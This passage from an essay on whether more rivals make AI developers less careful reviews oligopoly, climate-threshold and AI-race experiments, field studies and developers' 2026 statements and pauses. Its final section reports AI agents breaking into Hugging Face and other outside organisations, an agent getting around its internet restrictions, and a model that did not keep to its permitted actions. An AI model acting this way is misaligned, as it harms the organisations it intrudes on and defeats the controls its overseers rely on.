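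The change in incentives seems too small to explain such a sharp drop. If the firms in the example return to the selfish equilibrium after any breach, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.53 with two firms, 0.57 with three, 0.61 with four and 0.64 with five. Most people patient enough to cooperate with one rival would therefore be patient enough to do so with three. Doubt about the others is a more likely obstacle, because a firm that holds back loses money unless its rivals hold back too.

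More time does not seem to remove this doubt in larger groups. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods and confirmed an earlier finding that pairs slowly learn to cooperate. But none of their four-firm markets became permanently cooperative, and their average output stayed above the selfish equilibrium throughout.

These experiments suggest that four or more developers would find it hard to hold back merely by watching one another. But the firms in the experiments faced no risk of disaster, so the results cannot test the prediction of Fudenberg and Koh's model that a sufficiently dangerous technology makes each developer hold back without any threat from its rivals. Some of the experiments also prevented firms from communicating, whereas AI developers can at least make public statements about their plans.

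### When everyone shares the loss

Much of the laboratory evidence on shared losses comes from games about climate change. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the best-known one, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six players each receive €40 and pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, they keep the money they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90 percent only about half reached it.

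When the risk of loss was 90 percent, missing the target was an expensive mistake. Each player would keep €20 for certain if everyone paid a fair share, but only €4 on average if nobody paid. At 50 percent, both outcomes were worth €20 on average, so a group that paid nothing had not clearly made a mistake.

In this game, paying into the fund corresponds to taking precaution. However, the danger depends on the sum of everyone's payments, which differs from all three rules for total risk. A generous player can make up for a selfish one, while in Polborn's race nobody can make up for the least careful developer. The players also don't compete for a prize.

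Milinski's groups all had six players, but two later experiments varied the size. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) studied 351 students in Kunming, China, in groups of three, seven or eleven. The target was always 20 units per player, and a group that missed it had a 50 percent chance of losing everything. In about half of the groups, players could show the others how optimistic or dissatisfied they were by answering up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds.

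*Reducing the bystander effect via decreasing group size* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) compared pairs with groups of twenty in a similar game, again with a 50 percent chance of loss.

| Experiment | Players per group | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, no communication | 3 | 11 | just over 50% |
| | 7 | 8 | over 30% |
| | 11 | 8 | about 10% |
| Wang and colleagues, with communication | 3 | 10 | over 90% |
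| | 7 | 8 | over 60% |
| | 11 | 8 | about 20% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2 | 40 | 50% |
| | 20 | 4 | 0% |

Larger groups failed more often in both experiments, but few large groups were tested. With only eight groups, one more success raises the success rate by 12.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found nearly the same success rates when they repeated their experiment with students from northern China and with volunteers from 33 countries.

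The Kunming result is surprising because the average payment per player did not differ significantly between group sizes. Part of the explanation may be that individual differences tend to cancel out in a large group, whereas one or two unusually generous players can be enough in a small one. Suppose each player pays 18 units on average over the whole game, with a standard deviation of 6, and players do not influence one another. A group of three would then reach the required average of 20 about 28 percent of the time, a group of seven 19 percent of the time and a group of eleven 13 percent of the time. If players paid slightly more than 20 on average, larger groups would succeed more often than smaller ones. A higher failure rate in larger groups therefore does not prove that individuals took less care.

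In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, players did pay less in larger groups. They paid about 8.8 points each in pairs and 5.4 in groups of twenty, when a fair share was 10. In the large groups, they paid nothing in about 60 percent of their choices. This evidence comes from only 80 students, who apparently each played in both a pair and a large group. With a 50 percent chance of loss, they would also keep 10 points on average whether everybody paid a fair share or nobody paid anything.

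Wang and colleagues found that unsuccessful groups that could not communicate seemed to give up after falling a little behind the target, and their payments then dropped further. When players could communicate, even the groups that failed kept trying until the end. Giving up makes sense in this game, because a payment is wasted unless the group reaches the target. It makes less sense under separate hazards, where a developer's own care reduces the danger even if its rivals are reckless.

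Players in both experiments knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe, whereas developers approaching an unknown danger threshold do not know how much care is enough. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier experiments found that uncertainty about where a threshold lies encourages players to let others pay and makes groups less likely to reach it.

Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, studied a game somewhat closer to a race. Players in groups of eight shared a resource, and each earned more by taking more of it, but heavy use could destroy it for everybody. When the equilibrium carried a significant chance of destruction, the players destroyed the resource in every case, usually quite quickly. In another version, players could have earned nearly the maximum at a completely safe equilibrium, but they did not settle on it.

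That second result is evidence against Polborn's assumption that developers will settle on the safest of several equilibria. It agrees with Weber's coordination experiments, and here the players did face a possible loss. A comparison with smaller groups would be needed to tell how much of the failure was due to the number of users.

The number of rivals may also be uncertain. *Threshold and Group Size Uncertainty in Common-pool Resources* reports an experiment in which users of a resource did not always know how many others there were. Reducing uncertainty about group size and the threshold increased expected earnings, but eliminating uncertainty about group size reduced them. Telling developers exactly how many competitors they have may therefore not make them more careful.

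One way to manage a large field may be to divide it into smaller groups, each with its own target. Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, tested this with 396 German students in groups of nine. The target was €180, and a group that missed it had a 90 percent chance of losing its remaining money. When the nine played as a single group, their payments did not differ significantly from the target. When they played as three teams, and each team could earn a reward for approaching or reaching its own target of €60, their payments rose significantly above €180. Because the reward was worth up to €8 per player, the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the group.

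In another version, teams could pay to fine one another, and did so about nine times in each group of nine, but they contributed no more than teams without that option. Larger groups may also have more trouble setting up enforcement, judging by the title of Detemple and Kosfeld's *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*. This is a problem for Gan's conclusion that a common speed limit needs stronger enforcement when there are more laboratories.

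### Falling behind in a two-player AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play in pairs in a game framed as an AI race. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

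Unsafe choices raised a player's own chance of a setback, which could happen only if that player won or tied. For a player who always chose unsafe development, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they found no difference. The players' general willingness to take risks, estimated from a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

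Fernández Domingos and Han also found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In their fullest statistical model, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 percent.

Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often overall, but the evidence for this effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, a lead of one step reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This estimate was barely significant, and it was not significant when the statistical model left out players' first-round choices. In the same model, a lead slightly raised the odds that a player who had just chosen unsafe development would do so again. The researchers chose these analyses after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need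 to confirm the results.

A simpler explanation than fear of falling behind is also possible: players who lose the race cannot suffer a setback, so someone who is far behind has less to lose by taking risks. Armstrong's model has a similar effect because only the winner can cause a disaster. If losers could also cause a shared disaster, players who were behind would have more reason to be careful.

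The experiment always had two players, so it did not test the effect of adding rivals, but it suggests a possible effect that the models mostly leave out. Only one player in a pair can be behind, while nine can be behind in a field of ten. If people compare themselves with the leader, more of them might hurry in a larger field. Players would also see unsafe choices more often. If each rival independently made an unsafe choice half the time, a player would see at least one in 50 percent of rounds against one rival and in 94 percent of rounds against four. It remains to be tested whether people would respond to the most reckless of several rivals as they do to a single rival.

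### Programming contests and protein structures

Field studies have the advantage that contestants do work they know well. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) analysed 9,661 software contests in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*. They found that extra competitors reduce everyone's incentive to try, as the Tullock contest predicts, but also make it more likely that at least one will find an exceptionally good solution. This second effect was stronger for problems where contestants had little idea which approach would work, and adding competitors to those contests improved the best result.

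That is good for the sponsor of a software contest, who can use the best entry and ignore the rest. In a dangerous race, the worst entry may matter too. Suppose each entry's quality is a random number between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. The best entry scores 67 on average with two contestants and 91 with ten, while the worst scores 33 with two and 9 with ten. If quality includes safety, a larger field would, on average, make the best system safer and the worst one more dangerous. In that case, the result supports adding rivals only if the best system wins and the others do no harm, as under the winner-only rule.

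Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Race to the Bottom* that competition can reduce the quality of scientific work. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit them in a public database. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The database includes objective measures of each structure's quality, so Hill and Stein could compare work done under different amounts of competition.

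Structures that seemed especially promising beforehand attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but with lower-quality results. This pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first, which suggests that the race for credit was at least partly responsible.

The lower precaution on promising structures could come from the larger prize they offer as well as from the greater number of rivals. In Polborn's model, a larger prize makes developers less careful even if nobody joins the race. The pattern is weaker among less competitive scientists, but this does not separate the two effects, because those scientists care less about both the prize and their rivals.

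Neither field study involves a shared disaster. A programmer whose code fails does not harm the other contestants, and a poor protein structure may mislead later researchers but does not destroy the field. The studies show how people trade effort or quality for a better chance of winning, but not how much the fear of harming everyone, including themselves, would restrain them.

### What AI developers do about their rivals

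Some AI developers have said publicly how competitors affect their precautions. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

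More rivals make a condition like this harder to meet. Suppose developers' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, as in Armstrong's model with μ = 1, and a lead of 0.2 counts as significant. A developer then has a significant lead 32 percent of the time against one rival, 17 percent against two, 7 percent against four and 1 percent against nine. If every developer followed the same policy, the chance that any of them led by enough to pause would fall from 64 percent with two developers to 11 percent with ten.

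These figures would be less extreme if the best developer tended to be further ahead when it had more rivals. But even then, a typical developer would lead only 1/N of the time.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators do not necessarily slow a company down. Both companies were thus willing to become more open on their own, but a slower pace would depend on coordination with others.

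That coordination requires agreement from companies that see the problem differently. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). He also pointed out that Meta had held back one of its own models for safety and security reasons.

Several developers slowed down on their own in 2026. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

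In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

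These decisions are evidence that competition does not always prevent a developer from slowing down alone, but they do not show whether the same companies would have been more careful with fewer rivals. The pauses followed incidents or test results at the companies themselves, which would have given even a company without rivals a reason to stop. Lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation could also hurt the company responsible for an incident much more than its rivals, so its caution may not come from fear of a shared disaster.

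The effect of the number of developers is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes. AI systems became more capable, which probably increased the prize and the danger. Governments and the public paid closer attention after the break-ins, and in September six companies signed the White House accord. Each of these changes could affect precaution even if no company joined or left the race.

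Polborn's model shows how comparing total risk before and after a rival enters could mislead. In his race with α = 1 and danger proportional to looseness, total risk is 2.3 percent when there are two developers and v = 0.1. If the technology becomes more valuable and v rises to 0.2, total risk with the same two developers would be 4.3 percent. The larger prize attracts a third developer, however, and total risk is then 4.0 percent. The newcomer has lowered the risk, but an observer who saw only the rise from 2.3 to 4.0 percent might blame the newcomer for it.

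Even counting the developers is difficult. Six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*). The number of signatories is not a count of frontier developers, since they include Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company, and no Chinese developer.

The number of developers to count also depends on who can cause the disaster. Under the winner-only rule, a developer counts if it has a realistic chance of winning or if others believe it does. Under separate hazards, a company far behind the leaders still counts if its systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The winner-only count could therefore fall as the leaders pull ahead, even while the separate-hazards count rises because more companies have dangerous systems.
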